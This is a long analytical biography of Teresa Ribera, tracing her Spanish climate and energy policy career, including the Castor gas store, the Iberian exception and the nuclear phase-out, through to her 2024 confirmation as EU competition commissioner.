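# Teresa Ribera: from Spanish climate policy to EU competition chief

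## Who Teresa Ribera is, and her climate career to 2018

Teresa Ribera Rodríguez, born in Madrid on 19 May 1969, is a Spanish jurist and Socialist politician. Since 1 December 2024 she has been Executive Vice-President of the European Commission for a Clean, Just and Competitive Transition, and commissioner for competition policy. Before that she worked on climate and energy for two decades, as a civil servant and secretary of state in Madrid, head of a research institute in Paris, and, from June 2018, a Spanish minister.

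The Commission is the executive of the European Union. It has one member from each of the 27 member states, proposes EU laws and enforces existing ones. An Executive Vice-President coordinates the work of other commissioners and also runs a portfolio. In most fields, the Commission's proposals become law only if national governments and the European Parliament agree to them. But in competition, the Commission decides individual cases itself, and a company or government that disagrees has to challenge the decision in the EU's courts.

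The portfolio covers antitrust, merger control, State aid and a share in enforcing the Digital Markets Act (DMA). Antitrust law forbids cartels and the abuse of a dominant market position, and the Commission can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide turnover for breaking it. Under merger control, the Commission can approve large company mergers, attach conditions to them or block them. State aid is public money or advantages for companies, which EU law forbids unless the Commission allows them. The DMA sets conduct rules in advance for "gatekeepers", the very large digital platforms that businesses depend on to reach users. The European Commission's profile, *Teresa Ribera*, also lists a review of the merger guidelines and a new State aid framework to speed up renewable energy and clean-technology manufacturing. She also helps to coordinate the Clean Industrial Deal, the Commission's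 programme for cutting industry's emissions while keeping it competitive. Her climate record is therefore relevant both to how she polices subsidies and to her work on getting clean industry built.

### From the civil service to the climate office

Ribera earned a law degree from Madrid's Complutense University in 1992, then a diploma in constitutional law and political science. In 1996 she joined the Senior Body of State Administrators, the upper tier of Spain's general civil service, according to the European Parliament's *Teresa Ribera Rodríguez*, the CV for her 2024 confirmation hearing. She did legal work at the Ministry of Public Works and moved to the Environment Ministry as an adviser in January 1997. From 2001 she ran the compliance and development unit of the Spanish Office for Climate Change, according to *HE Ms Teresa Ribera Rodríguez*, a biography from the Indian research institute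 TERI. She also taught public law at the Autonomous University of Madrid.

Ribera headed the climate office from October 2004 and held the rank of Director-General from November 2006, according to *Dª Teresa Ribera Rodríguez*, the official CV from her time as secretary of state by MAPA, Spain's agriculture ministry. Some accounts say she took over the office in February 2005, but the CV is more exact.

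The office handled Spain's side of climate negotiations, both in the EU and internationally. Revista Índice (2005), a Spanish statistics magazine, interviewed her about data that May, just after the Kyoto Protocol had come into force and obliged industrial countries to limit their emissions. Data was an important part of the job because governments used countries' emissions figures to bargain over targets, and under Kyoto those figures also determined whether a country had met its target.

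### Secretary of State, 2008–2011

In April 2008 the government of José Luis Rodríguez Zapatero, the Socialist prime minister, appointed Ribera Secretary of State for Climate Change, one rank below minister. Her responsibilities went beyond climate policy to include environmental policy and the national weather agency, according to Club de Madrid's *Teresa Ribera*. Her department also ruled on the environmental impact of large projects. The Ministry of Industry ran energy policy, including the subsidies for renewable power, so much of what determined Spain's emissions was outside her control.

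She had taken part in the UN climate talks since 2000. Her term as secretary of state covered the Copenhagen conference of December 2009, which ended without a binding treaty, and the Cancún conference a year later, which turned much of Copenhagen's political deal into formal UN decisions. Between the two, in the first half of 2010, Spain held the presidency of the Council of the EU, where national governments meet. One official's influence on negotiations of that size is hard to identify, but her part in founding the International Renewable Energy Agency, an intergovernmental body that promotes renewables, is clearer. According to the European Parliament CV, she worked on the preparations and chaired the final preparatory conference, in Madrid.

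### The Castor gas store

The decision from these years that has followed her longest concerned Castor, a plan to turn the exhausted Amposta oil field, about 1,700 metres down and 21.6 km off the coast at Vinaròs, into an underground natural gas store. The construction group ACS held two-thirds of the developer, Escal UGS, according to AFP's *Spanish trial opens into quake-linked offshore gas project*. The store would hold 1.3 billion cubic metres of usable gas, plus 0.6 billion of "cushion" gas that stays in the rock to maintain pressure. On 30 May 2008 the cabinet approved an energy plan that put Castor in the most urgent category.

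Escal UGS applied to the Ministry of Industry for authorisation that August, and BOE (2010), the official gazette, shows that this required prior environmental approval. Ribera's department was legally responsible for issuing such approvals. She signed Castor's on 23 October 2009, on the proposal of her ministry's directorate for environmental quality and assessment.

The text of that approval, BOE's *Resolución de 23 de octubre de 2009* (2009), records that concerns about earthquakes were raised during the review. The file had been open since August 2005. In the first round of consultation, the Ebro Observatory, a scientific institute in the region, asked for a study of the frequency and magnitude of seismic activity, with tests to make sure that injection pressure would not fracture the rock. The ministry passed the replies on to the developer in January 2006. A public consultation that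 opened in September 2008 drew 141 submissions, and people living next to the site raised the danger of earthquakes. The approval states that the developer had answered the public's objections precisely.

Earthquakes are not mentioned after that. The analysis of impacts covers the seabed, water, soil, vegetation, landscape, marine life, archaeology and air quality in some detail, including floats for the anchors of the pipe-laying vessel and cypresses to screen the plant on land. It does not address tremors caused by injecting gas. The only entry under "conditions for the project" is about landscaping part of the onshore site.

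Escal UGS, the developer, began drilling in 2010. The earthquakes started on 5 September 2013, while it was injecting cushion gas in the trial phase. La Moncloa's official chronology, *Government will not re-open Castor gas storage facility* (2017), dates the order to stop injecting to 17 September and the last tremors to 4 October. The local news site Ebre Digital dates the Ministry of Industry's order to halt all injection to 26 September, two days after a magnitude 3.6 tremor. The strongest tremor reached 4.3, or 4.2 by the national geographic institute's measurement (González, 2014, *Relación de la secuencia sísmica con la inyección de gas*). By then Escal UGS had injected 115 million cubic metres of a planned 1.9 billion. It gave up the concession in July 2014, and the government, by then led by the conservative People's Party, granted €1.35 billion in compensation.

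Prosecutors filed a complaint on 28 December 2014 against the board of Escal UGS and various State officials and authorities, according to the Ministerio de la Presidencia, which serves the prime minister's office. A court in Vinaròs investigated about twenty people. They included civil servants from the old industry and agriculture ministries, staff of the state geological institute and the entire Escal UGS board, according to Canal 21 Ebre's *Arrenca aquest dilluns a Castelló el judici contra dos directius d'Escal UGS*. Only technical staff came under suspicion on the State's side, though the usual summary wrongly says this of the company too. None of the politicians who had backed the project, including Ribera, was among those investigated.

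By October 2019 the judge had narrowed the case to the company and two executives, its president Recaredo del Potro and its chief executive, Martínez Dalmau. He cleared the officials because they had shown no bad faith, according to the president of the victims' association. The trial opened in Castellón in October 2021, with prosecutors seeking six years in prison for each man. It covered how the company had handled the injections and the tremors, but not the approval that Ribera had signed, because the investigating judge had declined to examine the project's design and permitting. One witness, former Ebro Observatory director Joan Miquel Torta, did recall that the observatory's submissions to the first environmental review had gone unanswered, Ebre Digital reported.

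The court had acquitted both executives by 17 December 2021, when Ebre Digital's *El govern espanyol segueix endavant amb el segellament definitiu dels pous* (2021) described local anger that ACS was considering a claim for lost profits. La Marea's *Querella contra Florentino Pérez y cinco exministros por el almacén de gas* (2018) reported that citizens' groups had filed a separate criminal complaint at the National Court in Madrid in February 2018 against the president of ACS and five former ministers, among others. The court had shelved that complaint for good by September, according to Ebre Digital's *Citats a declarar dos perits d'Escal UGS i Enagás pel Castor* (2018).

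Critics have never accepted that only the company was responsible. Evelio Monfort speaks for the Plataforma Ciutadana en Defensa de les Terres del Sénia, a local group that had opposed Castor since 2007. In Ebre Digital's *La Plataforma del Sénia i els afectats pel Castor lamenten que només* (2019), he said that anyone who signs a permit answers for it, whatever their superiors told them, and that his group had warned of earthquakes in its first leaflet. He was talking about officials in general, but the argument plainly applies to a secretary of state. When Ribera became a minister in 2018, a leader of the green party Equo praised her climate record but named Castor as one of her questionable decisions, in a remark that Atalayar's *The indelible mark* later quoted.

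The best answer to the critics comes from a study that the government commissioned from seven professors at MIT and Harvard. They concluded that the gas injections had put the Amposta fault under stress, but that nobody could have determined this beforehand with the information available and standard methods, La Moncloa reported in 2017. That is a serious defence of anyone who signed in 2009, but it does not fully answer the complaint. The Ebro Observatory had asked the ministry for a study and pressure tests, not an earthquake prediction, and the approval could have required both the study and the tests. That earlier study might have found nothing. Responsibility for leaving it out was surely shared, since specialists had handled the file for four years before it reached Ribera, a lawyer, but the law gave her department the final decision and she signed the approval.

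In 2019 the government, with Ribera now environment minister, announced that it would close and dismantle the Castor store. Enagás, the gas network company that looks after the site, estimated that sealing the wells would cost almost €70 million, but work had not begun by September 2023. In December 2025 the Supreme Court ordered the State to pay Enagás about €250 million for maintenance and decommissioning. The company had gone to court after the ministry failed to respond to its claims, according to Diari Catalunya's *Spanish State ordered to pay 250 million euros to Enagás*.

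### IDDRI and the Paris Agreement

Ribera left office in December 2011, after the Socialists lost the general election. From September 2012 to May 2013, she was in charge of strategy and new foreign markets at Isofotón, a Spanish solar panel maker. In September 2013, she began working as senior adviser on international climate policy with the Institute for Sustainable Development and International Relations (IDDRI) in Paris, an independent policy research institute that works on climate, biodiversity, the oceans and the governance of sustainable development. She became its director in June 2014.

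Eighteen months later, in December 2015, governments adopted the Paris Agreement, under which nearly every country sets and reports its own climate targets. Biographies of Ribera tend to give her a part in it. A conference profile, Berlin Energy Transition Dialogue's *Teresa Ribera Rodríguez* (2021), credits her with enabling IDDRI to play "a key role" in the negotiation. Cleaning Up, an interview series on climate leadership, says more modestly that she focused on influencing the talks. The European Parliament CV links her to "approving the Paris Agreement" as an adviser in 2013–2014. That cannot be right, because the agreement did not yet exist.

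Profiles of this kind exist to flatter a speaker, so some caution is in order. Governments negotiated the agreement. A research institute had no vote, but it could publish analysis, bring delegates together and talk to the people drafting the text. IDDRI was well placed to do this before Ribera took charge, because Laurence Tubiana, its founder and previous director, was the French government's climate ambassador for the conference. Ribera seems to have run an institute with real access to the hosts during the decisive year and a half, but these biographies do not offer the evidence needed to credit her personally with any part of the outcome.

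Ribera began her return to Spanish politics while she was still in Paris. She had served Zapatero as an independent and joined the Spanish Socialist Workers' Party (PSOE) only in 2011. In June 2015 Pedro Sánchez, then opposition leader, recruited her to the expert panel preparing the party's election programme. She stayed at IDDRI for three more years, sat on the board of the Stockholm Environment Institute from 2016, and in 2018 joined an international group reviewing Germany's sustainable development strategy. That June Sánchez ousted the conservative government in a no-confidence vote and made her his minister for the ecological transition.

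## Minister for the energy transition, 2018–2024

In June 2018, Sánchez gave Ribera a ministry that put energy, climate and the environment under one minister for the first time. She became fourth deputy prime minister in January 2020 and third in July 2021. She left for Brussels in November 2024, less than a month after the Valencia floods, which overshadowed her move.

Her programme was to build wind and solar power quickly, close the coal plants and then the nuclear ones, and compensate the workers and districts that lost out, a policy known as "just transition". She defended the programme as industrial policy as much as climate policy, since Spain has plenty of sun and wind and almost no gas. In late 2021 the cabinet approved her plan to put €6.9 billion of public money into renewables, storage and hydrogen, hoping to attract another €9.45 billion from private investors. Renewables supplied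 just under 40% of Spain's electricity in 2018 and about 57% in 2024. The growth was partly due to much cheaper panels and turbines, but her ministry also ran the auctions and issued many of the permits. Rural campaigners objected that their land carried the solar and wind farms while the cities used the power. The conservative People's Party (PP) objected mainly to closing plants that still worked.

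### The sun tax and the coal agreement

One of her first measures, in October 2018, abolished the "sun tax", a set of charges that the previous PP government had introduced in 2015 for people who generated their own electricity. Part of it applied even to power that never left the owner's building. Installations of up to 10 kilowatts were exempt from the variable part, so few households paid much, but the paperwork and the threat of large fines put people off. There was a reasonable case for the charge, because a house with panels still relies on the grid at night, and if its owner pays less towards the network, the neighbours pay more. Ribera's reform kept charges on power drawn from the grid but removed them from power generated and used on site. By the end of 2024 Spain had about 8 gigawatts of self-consumption capacity, though high electricity prices and EU grants probably contributed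 as much as the repeal.

Later that month, Ribera, the unions and the mine owners agreed terms for closing most of the remaining private coal mines, with €250 million for the mining regions over roughly a decade. About a thousand miners and subcontractors stood to lose their jobs. Miners aged 48 or over could retire early, and younger ones received severance pay and retraining. The deal also covered restoring mined land and supporting new businesses.

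An EU decision of 2010 already required uncompetitive coal mines to close by the end of 2018 or repay their State aid, so the agreement settled only the terms on which the miners left. The unions called the agreement a model. Coal-fired power stations also closed quickly as the price of carbon permits rose, and by 2021 coal produced less than 2% of Spain's electricity.

The agreement protected the miners' incomes much better than it replaced the local economy. Its €250 million came to less than €30 million a year over the period of the agreement, for districts in several provinces, many of which had been losing people for decades. The best-known replacement project is at Andorra, in Teruel, where the utility Endesa closed a large coal plant in 2020. In 2022 Endesa won the right to connect about 1,200 megawatts of renewables there, in a tender that rewarded promises of local jobs and training.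 Wind and solar farms need many workers during construction but few once they are running.

### COP25 and the climate law

On 30 October 2019 Chile, facing mass protests, gave up hosting COP25, that year's UN climate conference. Spain offered to host it in Madrid, and Ribera's ministry had about a month to prepare for tens of thousands of delegates. The conference opened on time on 2 December. Chile kept the presidency, but Ribera helped to broker the closing text on countries' climate ambitions. The talks overran by almost two days and produced little, and governments failed to agree on rules for international carbon markets. Environmental groups complained that Endesa, then Spain's largest emitter, was among the sponsors.

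At home, parliament passed her Climate Change and Energy Transition Act in May 2021. By 2030 the law requires:

- greenhouse gas emissions at least 23% below their 1990 level
- at least 42% of final energy from renewables
- at least 74% of electricity from renewables

The law also requires climate neutrality by 2050 and bans new oil and gas exploration. Towns of more than 50,000 people must set up low-emission zones, and sales of new cars that emit carbon dioxide are to end by 2040. Ribera had infuriated carmakers in 2018 by saying that diesel's days were numbered, so the 2040 deadline was something of a concession.

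The far-right party Vox voted against the law. The PP abstained, as did the small green-left party Más País, which thought the targets too weak. The 23% target looks modest beside the 55% the EU had adopted for the whole bloc, although Spain started from a worse position because its emissions had grown strongly after 1990. In 2024 the government raised its planning targets to a 32% cut and 81% renewable electricity.

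### The Iberian exception

From 2021, gas prices threatened all of this because of how Europe's electricity market works. Each day, generators offer power for every hour of the next day. The market operator accepts the cheapest offers first, usually wind, solar and nuclear, and works upwards until supply meets demand. The last plant needed sets the price, and every accepted producer receives it, including those whose costs are close to zero.

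Gas plants set the price in only 15.9% of hours in Spain in 2021, and hydropower in 54.9%, according to the European Commission's *Production cost adjustment mechanism for the reduction of the electricity wholesale price* (2022), the decision that approved the Iberian scheme. But dam owners can save water for hours when power is more expensive, so they tend to bid around the cost of gas. Gas therefore influenced the price most of the time. Iberian electricity averaged €213 per megawatt-hour (MWh) in the first five months of 2022, up from an average of €47 between 2015 and 2020. About 10.6 million Spanish households and small firms were on a regulated tariff that followed the daily market, so they felt the increase immediately.

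Spain and Portugal asked for an exception, arguing that they were nearly an energy island. Their power lines to France had a trading capacity of 2,800 megawatts, equal to about 2% of the peninsula's generating capacity. EU leaders accepted the principle in March 2022, and Ribera and her Portuguese counterpart settled the main terms with the Commission on 26 April. The scheme started in mid-June.

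It did not cap the price of gas itself. Power stations went on buying gas at the market price and received a payment for each MWh of electricity they sold, on condition that they lowered their bids by the same amount:

payment = (market price of gas − cap) / 0.55

The cap was €40 per MWh of gas for the first six months and then rose by €5 a month. The 0.55 is the assumed efficiency of a gas plant, which turns 1 MWh of gas into 0.55 MWh of electricity. On 24 May 2022, shortly before the scheme began, gas in Spain cost €75 per MWh. At that price, the payment would be (75 − 40) / 0.55, or €63.6 per MWh of electricity. Without the payment, the plant would have to bid at least €136.4, its fuel cost for each MWh of electricity. With it, the plant could bid as if its fuel cost €72.7. The gas plant would be no better off. The saving came from wind farms, dams and reactors, which would also receive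 €63.6 less per MWh whenever a gas plant set the market price.

Electricity buyers paid for most of this through a charge on their purchases. Buyers with fixed-price contracts signed before 26 April were exempt until they renewed, because they did not yet benefit from lower prices. Storage operators were also exempt. The rest came from "congestion income", which grid operators earn when the line to France is full and prices on its two sides differ.

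The exemptions greatly reduced the early savings for buyers who had to pay. If gas plants produce 30% of the electricity in the example above, the payments average €19 across every MWh sold, and each buyer saves about €44 per MWh if all of them share the payments. If only 40% of consumption is liable, close to the Spanish figure for the first month, those buyers pay almost €48 and save only €16. These figures leave out the congestion income, which increased the savings. S&P Global (2022) reported that Spain's government forecast a 38% fall in the wholesale price but only about 15% for consumers. For industrial firms exposed to the market, the government expected 18–20%.

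Consumers saved around €5 billion between June 2022 and January 2023, according to S&P Global (2023). Any such figure depends on an estimate of what the price would otherwise have been, and critics disputed how much of the fall in wholesale prices reached people's bills. The gas price fell below the cap in February 2023, and the payments stopped. The two governments extended the scheme to the end of that year, but by then it served more as insurance against gas rising above the cap again.

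Critics also said the scheme encouraged Spain to burn more gas during a gas crisis. It did weaken the incentive to save electricity, and gas-fired generation rose sharply in 2022. But drought cut hydropower that year and many French reactors were out of service, so the scheme accounts for only part of the increase.

The complaint about France is stronger. French buyers could import power from subsidised Spanish plants without paying the charge. With the line full, and at the payment in the example, the subsidy on those exports would be up to €178,000 an hour. Spain recovered some of it because the Spanish and French grid operators normally split the congestion income equally, but Spain's half covered the subsidy only when the French price was more than about €127 above the Spanish one. The Commission accepted this because the line was so small and because restricting exports would have broken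 single market rules. A similar scheme in a country in the middle of the European grid would have subsidised its neighbours on a far larger scale.

### The nuclear timetable

Spain's seven reactors, at five sites, generate about 20% of its electricity. In 2019 their owners agreed with Enresa, the state radioactive waste company, to close them one by one between 2027 and 2035. Almaraz, a two-reactor plant in Extremadura, was to close first, in 2027 and 2028.

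Ribera's case for closing Spain's nuclear plants rested on cost and waste. The owners had signed the closure timetable, and running ageing reactors for longer would require new investment and produce more spent fuel, which Spain has nowhere to store permanently. The waste plan that the government adopted in December 2023 estimated the cost of waste management and dismantling at about €20 billion. It included a store at each plant, because no central site had proved politically possible, and a deep repository only in the 2070s. Ribera said the companies should pay, and in 2024 the government raised the fee they owe Enresa by about 30%. She also argued that a firm closing date gave investors in renewables and storage a reason to build.

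The owners replied that taxes and fees, not the reactors, made nuclear power expensive. Marta Ugalde, president of the industry association Foro Nuclear, also argues that reactors support the grid by providing "firm, synchronous, and inertial power", meaning they run in any weather and their heavy rotating machinery steadies the system. The PP also points to jobs. Almaraz employs about 4,000 people in a poor region and supplies more than 7% of the country's electricity, according to World Nuclear News' *Government approves extended operation of Almaraz plant* (2026).

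Her successors have already postponed the first closure date. In August 2026 the ministry extended Almaraz's licence to June 2030, giving one reactor about 32 extra months and the other about 20. It said the extension might shield consumers from price spikes caused by war in the Middle East and Ukraine. That concedes much of the industry's case, at least in the short term, because closing a reactor leaves more hours in which gas sets the price. According to RTVE's *La prórroga de la central de Almaraz pone en cuestión el calendario* (2026), the government insisted that the decision applied "exclusively" to Almaraz and that the last reactor would still close in 2035. García Rábade (2026) pointed out in *La prórroga de Almaraz incumple la fecha fijada en el pacto* that the extension broke the Socialists' promise to their left-wing partner Sumar, in the 2023 coalition pact, to start closures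 in 2027. The PP thought the extension too short.

The 2019 timetable still stands, apart from Almaraz, but it may not last much longer. In the general election of 29 November 2026, the PP and Vox won 184 seats on the provisional count, eight more than a majority, and both parties want to repeal the closure dates. The PP has promised to process extensions for all five plants within its first hundred days, subject to the nuclear safety regulator's approval, according to ECOticias' *PP y Vox suman 184 escaños en el escrutinio provisional* (2026). The same article noted that neither party had said how much electricity bills would fall. In early December there was still no new government. The PP leader, Alberto Núñez Feijóo, needs a deal with Vox to become prime minister, according to PBS News' *Conservative and far-right parties win Spain’s national election, defeating Pedro Sánchez* (2026).

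### The blackout of 28 April 2025

Ribera had been in Brussels for almost five months when mainland Spain and Portugal lost power at 12:33 on 28 April 2025. It was Europe's most serious blackout in over two decades. Critics blamed the policies from her time as minister, arguing that Spain relied too heavily on renewables and was phasing out the nuclear plants that could have steadied the grid. The government and some experts rejected this, as The Citizen's *‘Perfect storm’ behind 2025 Iberia blackout* (2026) reported.

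The nuclear part of the charge looks weak because the phase-out timetable had not yet closed any reactors. Four of Spain's seven reactors were running that day, and the other three were out of service for reasons unrelated to the phase-out.

The claim about renewables needs more care. According to The Sun Malaysia (2025), the immediate cause of the blackout was excessive voltage, the first known case of its kind. Grid operators keep voltage within limits partly by having power plants supply or absorb "reactive power", the part of alternating current that sustains electric and magnetic fields without doing useful work. If too few plants absorb it, voltage rises. Generators then disconnect to avoid damage, which can raise the voltage further and cause more generators to disconnect.

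A Spanish government committee reported in June 2025 that several failures had combined to cause the blackout. The grid operator, Red Eléctrica, had scheduled too few conventional plants able to control voltage, and some of those plants had absorbed less reactive power than they should have. Red Eléctrica disputed its share of the blame. A European investigation reached similar conclusions in March 2026. ENTSO-E (2026), the association of European grid operators, had convened a 49-member panel with chairs from two unaffected operators. The panel found many interacting causes, including oscillations on the grid, gaps in voltage control and rapid drops in output. According to pv magazine, its report spread responsibility among Red Eléctrica, conventional and renewable plants, and the rules they worked under. For example, staff were switching important voltage equipment by hand, which slowed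 the response.

The charge against Ribera has some force when it comes to those rules. Industry associations said in a statement carried by Strategic Energy (2025) that renewable plants had no legal right to take part in voltage control at the time. The authorities changed the relevant procedure only on 12 June 2025, six weeks after the blackout, according to PV Tech's *Over-voltage triggered Iberian blackout*. Spain had spent years adding solar and wind farms that could have helped hold the voltage steady, but the rules kept them from doing so. The energy regulator approves that procedure and Red Eléctrica runs the grid, so Ribera was not solely responsible for the delay. But she was the minister in charge of the expansion for six years, and the rules for operating the system did not keep up with it. Neither investigation supports the broader claim that a grid with this much renewable power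 is bound to fail.

### Her part in EU energy policy

In July 2022 the Commission proposed that every member state cut its gas use by 15%, in case Russia stopped deliveries. Ribera objected publicly that Spaniards had not lived beyond their means on energy, a pointed reference to what northern governments had told southern ones during the euro crisis. She also argued that Spain bought little Russian gas and had built a large network of terminals for liquefied gas, while its pipelines to France were so small that much of the gas it saved could not have reached Germany. Within a week, ministers agreed on a 15% target with exemptions that reduced Spain's share to about 7%. Her reasoning was sound for pipeline gas but weaker for liquefied gas, because a tanker that Spain doesn't need can sail to another country. Her position was also awkward because the Iberian exception was supporting gas-fired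 power at the time.

Spain held the presidency of the Council of the EU in the second half of 2023, so Ribera chaired the energy ministers as they negotiated a reform of the electricity market. The hardest dispute was between France and Germany over "contracts for difference", under which the state guarantees a producer a fixed price. If the guaranteed price is €60 and the market price is €40, the state pays the producer €20; if the market price is €100, the producer pays back €40. France wanted to use these contracts for its existing reactors, and Germany feared that this would give French industry cheap power. In October ministers agreed on a compromise that allowed the contracts for existing plants with safeguards on competition, and a deal with the European Parliament followed in December.

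The reform made these contracts the standard form of public support for new wind, solar and nuclear plants. It did not change the pricing rule, so the most expensive plant still sets the daily price. Spain had wanted to separate consumers' bills further from the price of gas. As chair, Ribera gave up some of what Spain had asked for to get an agreement that both France and Germany could accept.

Ribera took a more forthright stand on the Energy Charter Treaty, a 1990s agreement that lets foreign energy investors take governments to international arbitration when a policy change costs them money. In December 2020 she was one of the first European ministers to say that countries should leave if they could not reconcile the treaty with the Paris Agreement. She argued that it protected fossil fuel investments and so made closing them more expensive. Spain announced its withdrawal in October 2022,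 and other governments and eventually the EU did the same.

Spain had a stake in the matter because it had faced about 50 claims under the Energy Charter Treaty, more than any other country. Most came from investors in renewables whose subsidies Spanish governments had cut after 2010. Those investors believed the treaty made government promises on clean energy credible. Spain's withdrawal took effect in April 2025 but did not cancel their claims, and a clause in the treaty protects existing investments for another 20 years.

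## The 2024 European election and the dispute over her appointment

Ribera was still a minister when she led the PSOE's list in the European election of 9 June 2024. She suited Sánchez, who needed a well-known candidate for a difficult campaign and wanted a senior post for Spain in the next Commission. She campaigned for the European Green Deal, the EU's programme of climate laws, and warned that the conservatives would govern Europe with the far right. The PP focused on Sánchez, especially his amnesty for Catalan separatists and a criminal investigation into his wife.

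The PP won 34.2% of the vote and 22 seats, and the PSOE won 30.2% and 20 seats. Five years earlier the PSOE had finished almost 13 points ahead, but much of the PP's gain came from the collapse of the liberal party Ciudadanos. Ribera gave up her seat and stayed at the ministry. The leaders of the PP and Vox lists, Dolors Montserrat and Jorge Buxadé, took their seats, and both questioned her that November.

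### The nomination and the mission letter

Each EU government proposes a commissioner, the Commission's president assigns the portfolios, and the European Parliament votes on the whole team. Spain proposed Ribera that summer. On 17 September 2024, Commission President Ursula von der Leyen announced that Ribera would be an Executive Vice-President with the competition portfolio. According to Fortuna, in *Socialist Ribera becomes von der Leyen’s new right-hand woman*, her name had come up late for competition. Many had expected her to get a purely climate job.

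Von der Leyen gave each nominee a mission letter listing the tasks for the term. In Ribera's letter, she asked for a "new approach to competition policy" that would help European companies to "innovate, compete and lead world-wide", according to the law firm Norton Rose Fulbright. Ribera was to revise the 2004 guidelines that the Commission uses to judge mergers between competitors, giving more weight to innovation, resilience, investment and security. Large European companies, particularly in telecoms, had long complained that the Commission kept them too small to compete with American and Chinese rivals.

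She was also to deal with "killer acquisitions", in which a large company buys a small one to remove a future rival. EU merger control misses many of these because it depends on turnover. Its main test requires at least two of the companies to have EU sales of more than €250 million each, and a start-up with a promising product may have no sales at all. The Commission had got round this by accepting cases from national authorities that had no power to review the deals themselves. It used this method to prohibit the gene-sequencing company Illumina from taking over Grail, a developer of cancer tests. On 3 September 2024 the EU's Court of Justice ruled the method unlawful, so Ribera would have to find another way to review such deals.

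The letter also asked for the new State aid framework for clean industry. Ribera would share enforcement of the DMA with Henna Virkkunen, the Executive Vice-President for technology.

### The arguments for and against her

Ribera's supporters thought the job needed a negotiator. Fortuna reported that von der Leyen's circle wanted somebody of similar stature to Ribera's predecessor, Margrethe Vestager, whose cases against Google and Apple had made her one of the best-known people in Brussels. Several of the other nominees had little experience of government. The journalist Bernardo de Miguel (2024), in *Von der Leyen's economic turnaround takes Teresa Ribera to the top*, pointed to the Iberian exception, the electricity market reform and the agreements she had reached over two damaged wetlands, Doñana and the Mar Menor. He thought this record suited an industrial policy that had to satisfy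 large companies without giving up the climate targets.

There was also a case for putting climate and competition under one person. State aid rules affect which clean factories get built and in which countries, and Ribera had spent six years trying to get such projects built. She argued that competition could make the transition cheaper by keeping prices down and giving new companies a chance against established ones.

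Her critics said that she knew little about competition law, which was true of cartels and mergers. She did know the State aid rules from a national government's side, because the Iberian exception had needed the Commission's approval under them. Competition commissioners are usually politicians who depend on a large specialist staff, so the gap in her knowledge was less unusual than it sounded.

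Her record on nuclear power was a more specific worry. Ribera had defended Spain's closure timetable and had once called the EU's decision to label nuclear power a sustainable investment "a huge mistake", according to an article for CEPA, a think tank in Washington. New reactors rarely go ahead without public money, and as competition commissioner she would recommend whether the Commission should allow that funding. By the time of her appointment, she was promising not to obstruct countries that wanted reactors.

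Others feared that politics or Spanish interests would influence her decisions. CEPA's article reported that many expected her to favour Telefónica, Spain's largest telecoms company, which stood to lead any round of mergers in a market with 34 mobile operators. The Spanish state had bought a 10% stake in the company in 2024, while she was deputy prime minister. The European People's Party (EPP), the conservative group that includes the PP, called her "too radical, too green".

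### What she told Parliament

Three committees questioned Ribera for just over three hours on the evening of 12 November 2024, two weeks after floods devastated the province of Valencia. Right-wing members repeatedly caused uproar, and important questions about competition and digital policy got little attention, according to Table.Media's *Ribera* (2024). Her written replies, in the European Parliament's *Questionnaire to the Commissioner-designate*, are a better guide to her plans. The Brussels news service Agence Europe reported that on competition she announced no measures at the hearing beyond those in her replies.

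Ribera set out three priorities in writing for enforcing the DMA. She wanted to open closed systems, such as those on mobile phones, to smaller companies, give consumers a real choice over gatekeepers' terms, and let people control the data they generate. She said she would fine gatekeepers that broke the rules. At the hearing, the French liberal Stéphanie Yon-Courtin asked how she would find enough staff and whether gatekeepers should pay a fee towards their own supervision. Ribera agreed that the team was too small but did not take up the idea of a fee, according to the European Parliament's verbatim record, *Confirmation hearing of Teresa Ribera Rodríguez* (2024). When another member pressed her on staffing, she said she couldn't commit to anything before taking office.

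She was similarly careful about mergers. She wrote that the Commission should consider global competition, the scale that some investments require and possible efficiency gains, but must still prevent excessive market power. When asked at the hearing about creating European champions, she replied that the real obstacle was often a single market still divided along national lines, and that weakening competition at home was a poor remedy. When an Italian member asked whether she would help or hinder telecoms mergers, she did not answer, though this was the case in which people most doubted her neutrality.

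The German Social Democrat René Repasi asked her to back a "new competition tool", an idea from a report on competitiveness by Mario Draghi, the former president of the European Central Bank. The tool would let the Commission investigate and fix a market that works badly even if no company has broken the law. Ribera had written that the idea deserved "an in-depth reflection", and she told Repasi that she would first have to see whether existing powers were enough. She was a little more forthcoming with the Green member Rasmus Andresen, who was worried about food and energy prices. She suggested that the Commission might write guidelines on dominant companies that exploit their customers, alongside those it was already preparing on companies that shut out competitors.

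Her replies on State aid had more substance. She wrote that the previous Commission had approved more than €450 billion of energy and environmental aid, plus around €800 billion in response to the energy crisis. She wanted faster approvals but warned against "subsidy races" that richer countries would win. These aims conflict, since quick approval is most useful to governments with money to spend. She proposed steering more aid into projects shared by several countries, but gave no limit on what a single government could spend. A Czech member complained that approval for the Dukovany nuclear plant had taken nearly four years. Ribera promised simpler procedures in general and case-by-case decisions on reactors, and later added that large plants and small renewable projects need different kinds of aid.

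Ribera mentioned artificial intelligence only once in her written answers, when she promised to work on a plan for digitalisation and AI in the energy sector. Neither she nor her questioners raised it at the hearing.

Markus Ferber, a German member of the EPP, asked the best question about her independence. In 2021 the Commission had begun investigating whether Spain would be giving illegal State aid if it paid an arbitration award to investors whose renewable subsidies it had cut. Ferber asked how Ribera could judge this case when she had handled the dispute as a minister. She said that in such cases she would go to von der Leyen, who could give the file to another commissioner. Her answer covered cases she had worked on, but not new ones involving Spanish companies.

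### The Valencia floods

The floods of 29 October 2024 killed about 230 people in the province of Valencia. The PP governed the region and the PSOE governed Spain, and each blamed the other. At the hearing, Montserrat told Ribera that she was responsible for flood prevention, river management and climate warnings, and had hidden from the Spanish parliament to protect her new job. Buxadé held up a 2004 ministry announcement of a dam at Cheste, meant to protect 16 towns, including Paiporta and Catarroja, two of the worst-hit places in 2024. Fulvio Martusciello, an Italian member of the EPP, blamed a cost-benefit approach for leaving flood channels without investment.

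Ribera replied that the national government issues weather warnings and monitors the rivers, while the regional government alerts the public and takes measures to protect it. She said the warnings had come in time and that the University of Valencia and many town halls had acted on them that morning. She added that the financial crisis had stopped investment in the missing works, but that her ministry had revived the projects after 2018 and put many out to tender.

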